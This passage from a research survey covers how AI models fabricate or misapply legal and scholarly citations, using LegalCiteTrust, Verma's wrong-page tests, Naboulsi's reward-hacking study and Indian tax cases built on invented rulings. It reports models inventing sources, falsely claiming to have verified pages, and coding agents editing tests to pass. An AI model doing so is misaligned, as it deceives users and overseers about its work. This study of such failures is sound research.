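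| Accurate paraphrase | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Usually accepts |
| Genuine, but irrelevant to the claim | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Usually rejects |

The last row shows why matching a quotation only checks that the quotation exists. To test support, ResearchQA also lists passages that back each answer, usually two or three alternatives from every section the answer needs, and the model has to cite one from each section. GPT-5.4 covered 90% of the required sections and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 96%.

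A list like this can never be complete. ResearchQA includes questions with false premises, such as one about the placebo group in a study that had none. At first, a model that corrected the mistake got credit only for citing passages on the list. Imran and Solanky then accepted any genuine quotation from the paper, and the scores rose by about 65 points without any change in the models. The new rule is probably too generous, since a model that accepts the false premise and quotes a real but irrelevant sentence also gets full marks.

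## Citations in long research reports: the LegalCiteTrust test

A research agent is a program in which a language model searches for sources, reads them and writes a long report with references. Its reports are harder to check than a short answer, partly because they contain many citations. One agent in the LegalCiteTrust test cited about 19 laws and court cases per report. If each of 19 citations independently had a 95% chance of being sound, only 38% of reports would have no faulty citations.

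Many conclusions in a report also draw on several sources, so no single passage can confirm them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used an LLM judge to compare the main conclusions of reports with all the evidence in the documents they cited. In one example, a report concluded that a newer type of image model looked more promising than an established one. A paper it cited reported that the newer model got better ratings from people but a lower score on an automatic test.

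About a quarter of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 were materially stronger than the evidence, compared with about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, depending on the questions. Some agents opened few of the pages they cited. GPT Luna 5.6, for example, opened only 19%.

Agents also often divide the work between several models, which pass summaries to one another. A mistake in an early summary can then reach the report with a real link attached. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. LegalCiteTrust covers most of that chain for Chinese law.

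### Seventy-two research tasks

Li and colleagues started with 13,622 legal research documents and kept the 72 that cited at least one court case and at least five laws or other official rules. They turned each document into a task with a main question and a list of subtopics, then asked seven systems to write a report for each task.

GPT-5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.6-Plus worked without a search tool. Deli DR and Qwen DR are research agents, while Deli LegalAI and Farui are legal products with their own search. None of the seven is among the strongest systems of late 2026.

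Software extracts every law and court case that a report cites, along with the claim it accompanies, and retrieves the source from legal databases. It leaves out foreign laws and drafts. Each remaining citation gets three scores:

- Existence: a law scores 1 if the law and the article exist and are in force, 0.5 if the law has expired or has not yet taken effect, and 0 if the lookup fails. A court case scores 1 if the databases contain it and 0 if they don't.
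- Fidelity: an LLM judge compares the report's description with the source. An accurate description scores 1, one that omits a key condition 0.5, and one that contradicts the source 0.
- Applicability: the judge decides whether the source supports the claim. It gives 1 for full support, 0.5 if the claim goes further than the source, and 0 if the source is irrelevant or contradicts the claim.

A citation's trust score is the product of its three scores, and a report's trust score is the average over its citations. Suppose a report has four citations. One is flawless (1) and one can't be found (0). Another omits a key condition (1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5), and the last accurately describes an expired law but draws too broad a conclusion from it (0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25). The report's trust score is 1.75/4, or about 0.44.

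### More citations, more errors

The table gives the average scores per report, and the number of citations in all 72 reports.

| System | Citations | Existence | Fidelity | Applicability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 360 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 176 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek | 609 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Deli DR | 819 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
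| Deli LegalAI | 572 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 841 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Qwen DR | 1,381 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Farui's first place is misleading. Its reports covered less than half of what the tasks asked for, and a report with no citations automatically gets a trust score of 1. Every report also counts equally, however many citations it has. When Li and colleagues averaged over citations instead of reports, Farui's existence score for laws was 0.66, by far the lowest of the seven.

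The fidelity and applicability scores are probably too high as well. If the judge has no source text to check a citation against, the citation gets full marks for both. The only court case that GPT-5 cited in 72 reports could not be found, yet it scored 1 for fidelity and 1 for applicability. The trust score avoids this problem because it is multiplied by the existence score, so an existence score of 0 makes the trust score 0.

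Qwen DR cited the most sources and had the lowest trust score. It was also the only system to cite court cases in large numbers, and the databases had no match for 37 of the 158 it cited.

Search tools didn't solve this. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-Plus a tool for searching laws, which raised its trust score from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding a case search increased the number of court cases it cited from 2 to 146, but 29 of them had no match and the trust score fell to 0.74. The case search was still useful because the reports cited more legal authority, but there were also more citations to check.

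Feeding the test results back to the model helped more. When Qwen3.6-Plus revised its reports using only the existence results, the trust score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. With all three sets of results, it rose to 0.89. Part of that gain came from cutting the number of citations from 995 to 822. The same kind of automatic check both guided the revisions and scored them, so an independent lawyer might have found a smaller improvement.

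### How well did people agree with the scores?

A legal expert reviewed 837 of the automatic judgments. The table shows how often the expert chose the same label.

| Test | Laws | Court cases |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 98.8% of 257 | 86.9% of 107 |
| Fidelity | 87.6% of 137 | 87.7% of 65 |
| Applicability | 86.3% of 204 | 95.5% of 67 |

Some disagreements didn't affect the score, because "consistent" and "minor omission" both earn 1. Lookups were almost as reliable as the expert's for laws but not for court cases, which makes the figure of 37 missing cases less certain.

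A second expert independently reviewed the judgments on laws. The two experts always agreed on existence, but on fidelity they chose the same label only 79.6% of the time. The LLM judge agreed with the main expert more often than the second expert did. The main expert had led the work on the scoring rules, so the judge may partly have learned one person's way of deciding what counts as faithful. Li and colleagues describe the results as agreement with their rules, not with objective legal truth.

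### Three ways for a citation to fail

A report by Deli DR cited the "Public Data Management Regulation" as legal authority. The title sounds official, but the software could not match it to any legal document. A reader who trusted the citation would think the analysis rested on a binding rule. Li and colleagues treat the title as a hallucination, which is plausible, though they acknowledge that the software would also fail to match a valid source missing from their databases.

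Qwen DR made a mistake that no existence check could catch. It cited a real appeal judgment about a family's property agreement, in which one clause transferred a right to use land. Qwen DR's report incorrectly stated that the court had treated the clause as a gift contract. One of the parties had argued this, but the court rejected the argument, holding that the clause was part of a larger agreement and could not be read separately as a gift. The words "gift contract dispute" appeared in the case only as the name of the type of dispute.

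In the remaining example, Qwen DR cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law for the claim that a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement is exempt from the donor's usual right to take back a gift. The article is real, and the main problem is that it doesn't support the claim. It lets donors take back a gift before the property changes hands, except for notarised gifts and those that serve the public interest or a moral duty. It doesn't mention divorce. Read alone, it supports the opposite conclusion, because a gift that fits none of these exceptions can be taken back. The claim may still be correct under another rule.

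### Where the errors enter

LegalCiteTrust grades only the finished report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of three open-source research systems (MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q) to find out which model made each mistake. In all three, a "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" writes notes from the results, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a "reporter" that writes the first draft.

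One AI-Q report was about Google Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs software on groups of machines and can add or remove machines as demand changes. The researcher, a small Nvidia model, wrote that users could put these changes on a daily or weekly schedule, and gave the commands for doing so. It had invented the procedure, and the commands contained options that don't appear in Google's documentation. The note still linked to the real documentation page on automatic scaling.

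The orchestrator, GPT-5.2, then shortened the procedure to a vague recommendation to schedule limits on the number of machines. This removed the commands, the part a reader could most easily have tested. The model kept the link and added another to the official documentation. Its sentence was faithful to the note, so comparing the two would reveal nothing wrong.

To trace errors like this, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence in the report that its citations don't support. An LLM judge checks whether the orchestrator's sentence follows from the material it received and carries the right citations. If it does, the judge repeats the check on the note behind the sentence, and so on back to the original web page. The judge sorts the errors into four types:

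- The material doesn't fully support the sentence, which Hirsch and colleagues call a hallucination.
- The sentence depends on material that had no citation.
- The material had citations, but the model dropped them all.
- The model kept some citations but lost others that the sentence needed.

On 20 questions, citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The table shows which model introduced the errors that reached the final report.

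| System | Orchestrator | Reporter | Researcher | Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 84.7% | – | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | – | 0% | 0% |

The invented Google procedure is not typical, since most of the errors in AI-Q's reports began with the orchestrator. But in a sample of sentences, 70.8% of the researcher's had an error, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Many of the researcher's faulty notes presumably never reached the report. The method also works backward from the report and stops at the first faulty step, so if both models made a mistake, it counts only the orchestrator's. The orchestrator's share of the errors is therefore probably somewhat too high.

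About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations, and the other 30% were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which uses the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B for every role, 95% of errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the models matters more than how the system divides the work, but they didn't test this by swapping the models.

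These percentages depend on the judge, GPT-5 mini. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it chose the same category as human annotators 76% of the time.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the web pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%. With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, some of that gain could be due to chance.

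### The right case, the wrong page

The Chinese divorce example shows that a real source on the right subject can still fail to support a claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models notice this in American law. Verma took genuine citations from court opinions and from briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court, and altered some of them in one of three ways:

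- An unrelated case replaced the cited one.
- Another case from the same document replaced it.
- The case stayed the same, but the page number changed.

Verma tested 14 configurations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Each received the paragraph and the text of the cited case, or only the cited page if the citation gave one. It had to decide whether that text supported the claim and explain why. The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

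In one item, a court had quoted a rule that statements "must be analyzed in context". The correct citation was to page 364 of a case about Donald Trump's casinos. Verma changed it to page 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation and wrote that the source "explicitly says" something very similar, in words that are not on the page.

About two-thirds of GPT-5's missed errors came with this kind of explanation. A lawyer who read only the explanation would think the model had checked the page.

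Verma then told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a source just because it was on the right topic. The table shows the results for some of the models on court opinions. False alarms are given as a share of the correct citations.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | False alarms | Caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
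| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |

The stricter prompt made every model more likely to reject good citations as well as bad ones. These figures may slightly understate the models' performance, because an altered page can support the claim by chance. Three legal analysts reviewed a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The test includes none of the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

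### What software can check and what needs a lawyer

Existence is the easiest of the three tests to automate, especially for laws, where LegalCiteTrust's lookups almost always agreed with the expert's verdict. For court cases, software can reliably confirm a match, but a person should check every citation it fails to match.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from American briefs and had agents search for them. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases. These were fairly easy to spot, because the planted citations named series of law reports that don't exist. The excerpts also contained 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Some of these cases are only in commercial databases,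 which people without a lawyer often can't afford.

Software can do part of the fidelity test. Matching quoted words against the source works well if the text is clean, and GPT-5 found 95% of the quotations that Liu and colleagues had altered. For paraphrases, an LLM judge can pick out passages for review, but it is not reliable enough to approve a summary of a judgment that matters to the outcome, since even the two experts in LegalCiteTrust often disagreed about fidelity.

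A lawyer still has to judge whether a cited source applies. The judge's high agreement with the expert in LegalCiteTrust doesn't show otherwise, because most of the citations there were sound. Verma tested the harder situation, in which the source is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. Verma's yes-or-no question also leaves out much of what a lawyer has to consider, such as whether the court must follow the earlier decision and whether a later one has overruled it.

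The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations. Suppose 50 citations in a brief of 1,000 point to the wrong page, and GPT-5.4 checks all 1,000 as accurately as it checked court opinions under the ordinary prompt. It would catch about 30 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 124 good citations. A lawyer who read only the 154 flagged citations would save a lot of time but miss the other 20 errors, so the citations the argument depends on need reading even if the model doesn't flag them.

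## An experiment on why models invent citations when asked for sources

Checking can reveal that a citation was invented, but not why the model invented it. Naboulsi (2026) tested two explanations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*

One explanation is that the model lacks the reference it needs and generates a plausible one instead. If so, larger models and better search tools should gradually solve the problem. The other is that training has rewarded answers that look sourced. A rater who never opens the references will rate an invented one as highly as a real one, so training could encourage invention even in a model with extensive knowledge.

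Topaz and colleagues found that when models fabricated references in biomedicine, the references were generally new. There was little sign that models were repeating fabricated references already in print, which would be a simpler explanation.

### Reward hacking and post-training

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to capture. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives coding agents programming problems that they can "solve" by editing the test files. The program then passes its tests but doesn't work. With citations, the measure would be whether an answer looks sourced, and the goal would be an answer that really is sourced.

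The idea is related to Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests reward guessing, but Naboulsi looks for the effect in models at different stages of training. The first stage of training, on predicting text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and often ignores instructions. Post-training then turns it into a chatbot, typically in three stages:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers.
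- In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same question, and becomes more likely to write the kind that raters preferred.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which receive scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers use only tasks that software can mark, such as maths problems.

### Nine hundred questions

Naboulsi published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before querying any model, a practice called pre-registration. The 900 questions were also frozen in advance, so nobody could adjust them to suit the results. They cover US federal case law, science and medicine, with 300 questions each, divided equally into three types:

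- Known items are about works that a competent model should be able to cite, such as Supreme Court decisions with at least 100 later citations.
- Obscure items are about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, which a model is unlikely to have memorised.
- Unanswerable items are about works that don't exist.

To confirm that each made-up work didn't exist, Naboulsi searched CourtListener, the medical database PubMed, and the scholarly databases Crossref and OpenAlex. A made-up work failed this check if its title was within about three letters of a real one. For example, "Aspirin after Minor Stroke" would fail if there were a paper called "Aspirin after Minor Strokes".

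That search would miss a real paper whose title had a similar meaning but different words, such as "Low-Dose Aspirin Following Mild Stroke". Software also compared the meaning of each candidate with the five closest search results, and rejected the candidate if its similarity to any of them reached 0.85, where 1 means identical. In a trial on 30 pairs of near-duplicates, this check rejected all 30, and the lowest similarity was 0.912. It also rejected three of six pairs of papers that were related but different. Such mistakes do no harm here because they only discard usable questions, whereas it would be harmful to keep a question that has an answer.

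The proof that the made-up cases don't exist depends on how complete the databases are. Naboulsi left out state courts because CourtListener is missing some of their unreported decisions, and the search could have missed a real case that matched a made-up one.

Commercial providers rarely release their base models, so the main experiment used open-weight models. It tested twelve checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. These came from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, each as a base model and after each of three stages of post-training. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters as a base model and as a finished chatbot. The original plan listed 23, but there wasn't enough computing power for all of them.

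Each checkpoint answered every question from memory with four different prompts, which makes 43,200 answers for the original twelve:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, with no mention of sources
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.

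The study counts an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations is fabricated, so an answer with no citations counts as not fabricated. It checks only whether the cited works exist, so a model that cites a real but irrelevant paper passes, even if the question is unanswerable.

Naboulsi reports two versions of the results. The "registered pipeline" scores the answers as planned, while the "corrected pipeline" also re-examines citations that the databases had accepted as real. The figures below are from the corrected version unless stated otherwise.

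### What a request for citations did

The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation, after adjusting for differences between questions and checkpoints.

| Models | Question alone | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The difference between the two changes was 39.5 + 8.3 = 47.8 points. This is the study's main result, and it is far too large to be due to chance. For legal questions alone, the difference was 42.5 points.

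The base models have low rates because they seldom cite anything, even when asked for citations. Across all prompts, the OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the finished chatbot.

With fifteen checkpoints, the difference fell to 41.5 points. The post-trained models behaved almost exactly as before, but the Qwen2.5 base model behaved differently from the other base models, with its rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why. If the label "base model" is accurate, a model can evidently develop this behavior without post-training.

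A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for invented references. The three-paragraph prompt tests this by asking only for a long answer. The post-trained models fabricated citations in about 74% of answers when asked for citations and 45% when asked only for a long answer, leaving a difference of 28.4 points that length can't explain. On the registered pipeline, the difference is 12.6 points.

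Part of the rise occurs because the citation prompt asked for at least two citations, and an answer with more citations is more likely to include an invented one. If each citation has a 40% chance of being invented, the chance that an answer counts as fabricated is 40% with one citation and 64% with two (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect of asking for citations shrank considerably but did not disappear.

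The next table gives unadjusted rates for base and post-trained models together.

| Type of question | Question alone | Citations requested | Long answer requested | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

Asking for two citations had its largest effect on questions about well-known works, where fabrication nearly tripled. This is probably because a model may be able to cite the famous ruling in the question but have to invent the second citation.

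On unanswerable questions, asking for a long answer led to more fabrication than asking for citations. Perhaps this is because a long answer about a work that doesn't exist requires more invented description.

The last column is the most useful for users. A single sentence allowing uncertainty reduced fabrication on every type of question, including from 55% to 14% on unanswerable ones. But the share of answers with any citation also fell, from 68% to 32%, so the models probably left out some good references too.

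### Where in training the rise occurs

After post-training, fabrication on questions about obscure works rose from 4.8% to 56.7% across the four prompts. The paper's abstract presents this as the overall rise. With fifteen checkpoints, the rate rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. The unadjusted rates for all questions show when the rise happened.

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
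|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning. This fits poorly with the reward-hacking explanation, because at that stage the model only imitates examples and nobody scores its answers. Preference training added another 12 to 16 points, which fits the explanation better, and the final stage added almost nothing.

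Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where a model should be most likely to invent a citation because a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. A model that merely lacks the reference should behave much the same on obscure and unanswerable questions, since it can't give a correct citation for either.

The prediction failed. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size at the usual significance threshold, so the failure was weak evidence against the prediction. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the rise for obscure works was slightly less steep than for known ones, if it differed at all.

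That is evidence against the prediction, but weaker evidence against reward hacking in general. A rater who doesn't check them would reward invented references on any question, including an unanswerable one.

### Would raters prefer these answers?

Training can reward invented citations only if the scoring favours answers that contain them. To test whether a careless scorer would do this, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model that used only surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and journals looked. It had no information on whether the works existed. Naboulsi then gave it 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one from the base model and one from the finished chatbot. It chose the chatbot's answer 86% of the time.

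Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. When both answers in a pair had the same number, the scorer chose the chatbot's 52% of the time, close to chance. A scorer that counts citations would therefore favour the chatbot, but there is no evidence that convincing details in the references would affect its choice.

The experiment also doesn't show how people and models rate answers in real training. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of more than 24,000 paired conversations with search-equipped chatbots, users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found the opposite for experts. They analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who had access to the sources. Substantially more citations (one standard deviation) lowered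 an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while a wider variety of sources raised it by 1.8.

Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs. None clearly rated answers with more citations higher, and the only one trained specifically to score answers clearly rated those with fewer citations higher. Whether training rewards quantity therefore depends on who or what rates the answers. Naboulsi has no data on who or what rated answers during training for the models in the study.

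### A judge that called real works fabricated

Naboulsi's software first looked up every citation in databases, but its verdicts matched human labels for only 46% of a sample of 50. It often couldn't tell an invented work from one missing from the databases, so an LLM judge with web search checked the 31,980 citations that the databases had not confirmed, using up to three searches for each.

The judge's verdicts changed partway through. The records had no timestamps, but Naboulsi could see the change by reading them in the order the software had saved them.

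| Citations | No checking recorded | Judged real | Judged fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% |
| Next 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% |
| Last 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% |

The mix of questions, prompts and models was nearly the same in all three groups, so the change was in the judge. For questions about well-known works, the share of citations judged real fell from 66% in the first group to 55% in the second. A judge that can't reach a page may treat the failed search as evidence that the work doesn't exist. Failed searches can't be the whole explanation, because the judge still called about half of the citations fabricated after it resumed normal checking. Naboulsi could not establish the cause.

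As in İlter's audit, a fault in the checking looked exactly like fabrication by the models. A fault that affects all prompts equally mostly makes the differences between them look smaller, but one that affects one prompt more than another can create a difference that isn't there.

Naboulsi found no clear sign that the judge had changed more for some prompts or training stages than for others. A related test, based on how much checking the judge recorded, found a difference only for the prompt that allowed uncertainty. When the judge re-examined 500 citations with identical instructions, it changed its verdict on 17% of those from the first group and 16% of those from the second. With only about 62 citations per prompt in each group, this check could have missed a moderate difference between prompts.

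Naboulsi also compared the system's verdicts with human labels made without seeing those verdicts. In the first sample of 50 citations, the databases and judge together matched the human labels 96% of the time. But 88% of those citations were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%.

A second sample of 150 contained far more fabrications. The system's accuracy on it was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". The judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the databases and accepted a citation, and in 48 of the 60 where it labeled a citation fabricated, so its typical mistake was to reject real works.

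The worst results were for citations that the databases had confirmed but the judge had never examined. Of the 20 in the sample, 8 were fabricated. A lookup can seem to succeed when, for example, a wrong identifier leads to some other real work. The judge later examined all 6,852 such citations that could change how an answer was counted, and rejected 1,836.

This correction is the difference between the two pipelines. Answers to the citation prompt contained the most unexamined citations, and so most of the hidden fabrications, which is why the gap between the citation prompt and the long-answer prompt grew from 12.6 to 28.4 points. The corrected figure may be too high, because the judge also rejects some real works and has more chances to do so in answers with more citations. The true gap could well lie between the two figures.

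The study may have undercounted invented legal citations. Its judge had no access to CourtListener, and a quick web search can confirm that a case with a given name exists without showing that the volume and page are right. The judge rated 57% of legal citations as real, compared with 34% of scientific and 27% of medical ones.

Naboulsi made all the human labels alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with the labels. The paper treats the differences between conditions as its durable finding and the absolute rates as rough estimates.

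### "Possibly, but not proven"

That is Naboulsi's own answer to the question in the paper's title. The results fit the idea that training rewarded citations nobody checked, but they also fit ordinary instruction-following. Post-trained models do what users ask, and a model that has to give two citations but can't look anything up will invent some, even if its training never rewarded invention.

Much of the evidence fits this second reading at least as well. Most of the rise came when the models learned to imitate answers, and the request had the largest effect when the prompt required two citations but only one good one was available.

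Other studies have linked requests for citations to fabrication. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Software found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any. When the prompt asked for references, the software classed 11.4% to 56.8% of them as hallucinated, depending on the model. Naser concludes that the prompt causes the fabrication. But a model that cites nothing can't fabricate a citation, so this comparison doesn't explain why so many of the requested references were invented.

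Naser also found that all ten models did worse when asked for recent works than for seminal ones, which probably appear more often in training text. This supports the idea of a gap in knowledge. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026), a much smaller test of 36 documents from four systems, found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references.

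Naboulsi also examined the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot while it processed its own citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation, a simple classifier trained on this activity could pick out the fabricated one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The model's activity differs when it invents a citation, but that doesn't show that the model knows it is inventing one.

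The earlier result that Naboulsi considers closest is also in dispute. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback can unintentionally teach models to mislead the people who rate them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026) re-examined that study's code. In one task, the model answered questions about a story, but in 86% to 88% of examples the software had cut the story too short to contain the answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, was given none of the story. When Fluri and colleagues fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They repeated only one of the experiments, and they accept that the underlying risk is plausible.

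To decide between the explanations, a researcher could train three copies of one fine-tuned model, each with a different reward. The first copy's reward would count all citations without checking them, the second's would count only citations to works that exist, and the third's would ignore citations. If fabrication rose mainly in the first copy, although all three followed other instructions equally well, the unchecked reward would be the cause. An equal rise in all three would rule out that explanation.

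Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, ran part of such an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving aside a small penalty for sentences without citations, the reward for an answer was

(real references − 2 × invented references) / all references

or −1 if the answer had no references. After training on questions about COVID, the share of invented references in answers to 40 other medical questions fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. Changing the reward therefore changed how often the model fabricated. But no copy received a reward for unchecked citations, so the project doesn't show that such a reward causes fabrication.

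The average score after training was still −1.31. The model would have scored −1 by citing nothing, yet it kept giving between seven and eight references per answer. More than three quarters of them were invented, even though each invented one lowered the score. Missing knowledge is probably a large part of the problem in a model this small.

Naboulsi's models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which invented almost no sections of Thai law. The main experiment included no commercial models. In an exploratory pilot with a Claude Haiku model, asking for citations and asking for a long answer both increased fabrication, but asking for a long answer increased it more. The results for open-weight models may therefore not apply to commercial ones.

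### When the citation is in the question

Users also put citations in their own questions, and some of those are invented too. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built a benchmark called AuthorityBench to test how citations in a prompt affect a model's answers. It pairs 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, medicine and law with real and invented citations. In a hypothetical example, a prompt begins "According to Okafor et al. (2014)" and then states the claim. They compared how seven models responded to the same claims with and without a citation.

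Every model made the most errors when a true claim came with an invented citation. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 points (DeepSeek V3.2) to 22 points (Llama 3.1 8B), with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 15. Real citations also raised it in six of the seven models.

When claims were false, invented citations reduced errors in Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but tended to increase them in Gemma and Phi models. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation makes the first group evaluate claims more critically. If citations instead made those models more likely to reject any claim, that would explain both their better results on false claims and their worse results on true ones.

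Legal claims were the least affected in all seven models, and the effect was often too small to distinguish from chance. Legal citations did little harm to answers about law. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation and 36% with a citation from another field. Khurana and colleagues think the distinctive format of case citations may lead models to apply a stricter standard. They also suggest that error rates without citations were too low to leave much room for an increase, but a low rate has more room to rise than a high one.

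The legal claims all come from a set of multiple-choice questions about American court decisions, so claims about statutes or other countries' rulings might give different results. The LLM judge that marked the answers could not check whether a cited source existed. The legal result therefore shows that an invented ruling seldom changed a model's verdict on a claim, but not that the models noticed the ruling was invented.

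## Decisions about individuals that rested on invented rulings: India and Tasmania

Officials in India and Australia have signed decisions citing court rulings that never existed, and the people affected had to go to court to undo the decisions. Each decision concerned one person or company, whereas the US agency funding notices and South African national policy that also contained invented references apply to everyone.

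### KMG Wires: nine times the declared income

KMG Wires, an Indian company, declared an income of Rs 3.09 crore (30.9 million rupees) for the assessment year 2023-24. On 27 March 2025 the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses income tax online without meeting taxpayers, assessed the company's income at Rs 27.91 crore (279.1 million rupees). The company went to the Bombay High Court, which set the assessment aside on 6 October 2025. Taxheal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the court's order. LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment* (2025) gives the same parties, court and totals.

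The increase arose because the tax officer refused to accept about Rs 2.16 crore of purchases from a supplier, Dhanlaxmi Metal Industries, and treated Rs 22.66 crore of loans from the company's directors as taxable income.

The officer supported the second addition with three rulings on how much of the loans to count, and none of them exists. Under section 68 of the Income Tax Act, an officer can tax money a company has received if the company can't properly explain where it came from. The officer added the peak balance, the largest amount the company owed its directors at any time in the year. That included the opening balance, the amount it already owed when the year began.

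If a company starts the year owing its directors Rs 20 crore and borrows another Rs 2 crore, its peak balance is Rs 22 crore, but only Rs 2 crore arrived that year. KMG's lawyer told the court that several high courts, including Bombay's, had held that an officer can't add the opening balance under section 68. If the lawyer was right, the three invented rulings supported the opposite of the real law.

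The tax department's lawyer called the references an error and said that an officer had corrected it with a "rectification order" on 22 September 2025. The company had already sued by then. According to KMG's lawyer, the department never submitted this correction to the court. The department still maintained that the addition was right.

The assessment had other serious faults. A notice dated 4 March 2025 gave the supplier, Dhanlaxmi, until the next day to reply. Dhanlaxmi replied on 8 March with about 100 pages, including invoices and transport receipts. The assessment, issued nearly three weeks later, stated that no reply had come, and the officer rejected the purchases mainly for that reason. The department did have another reason for doubt, since its staff had visited the supplier's address and found no such business there. The officer also never warned the company about the addition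 for the loans or showed it how the peak balance had been calculated.

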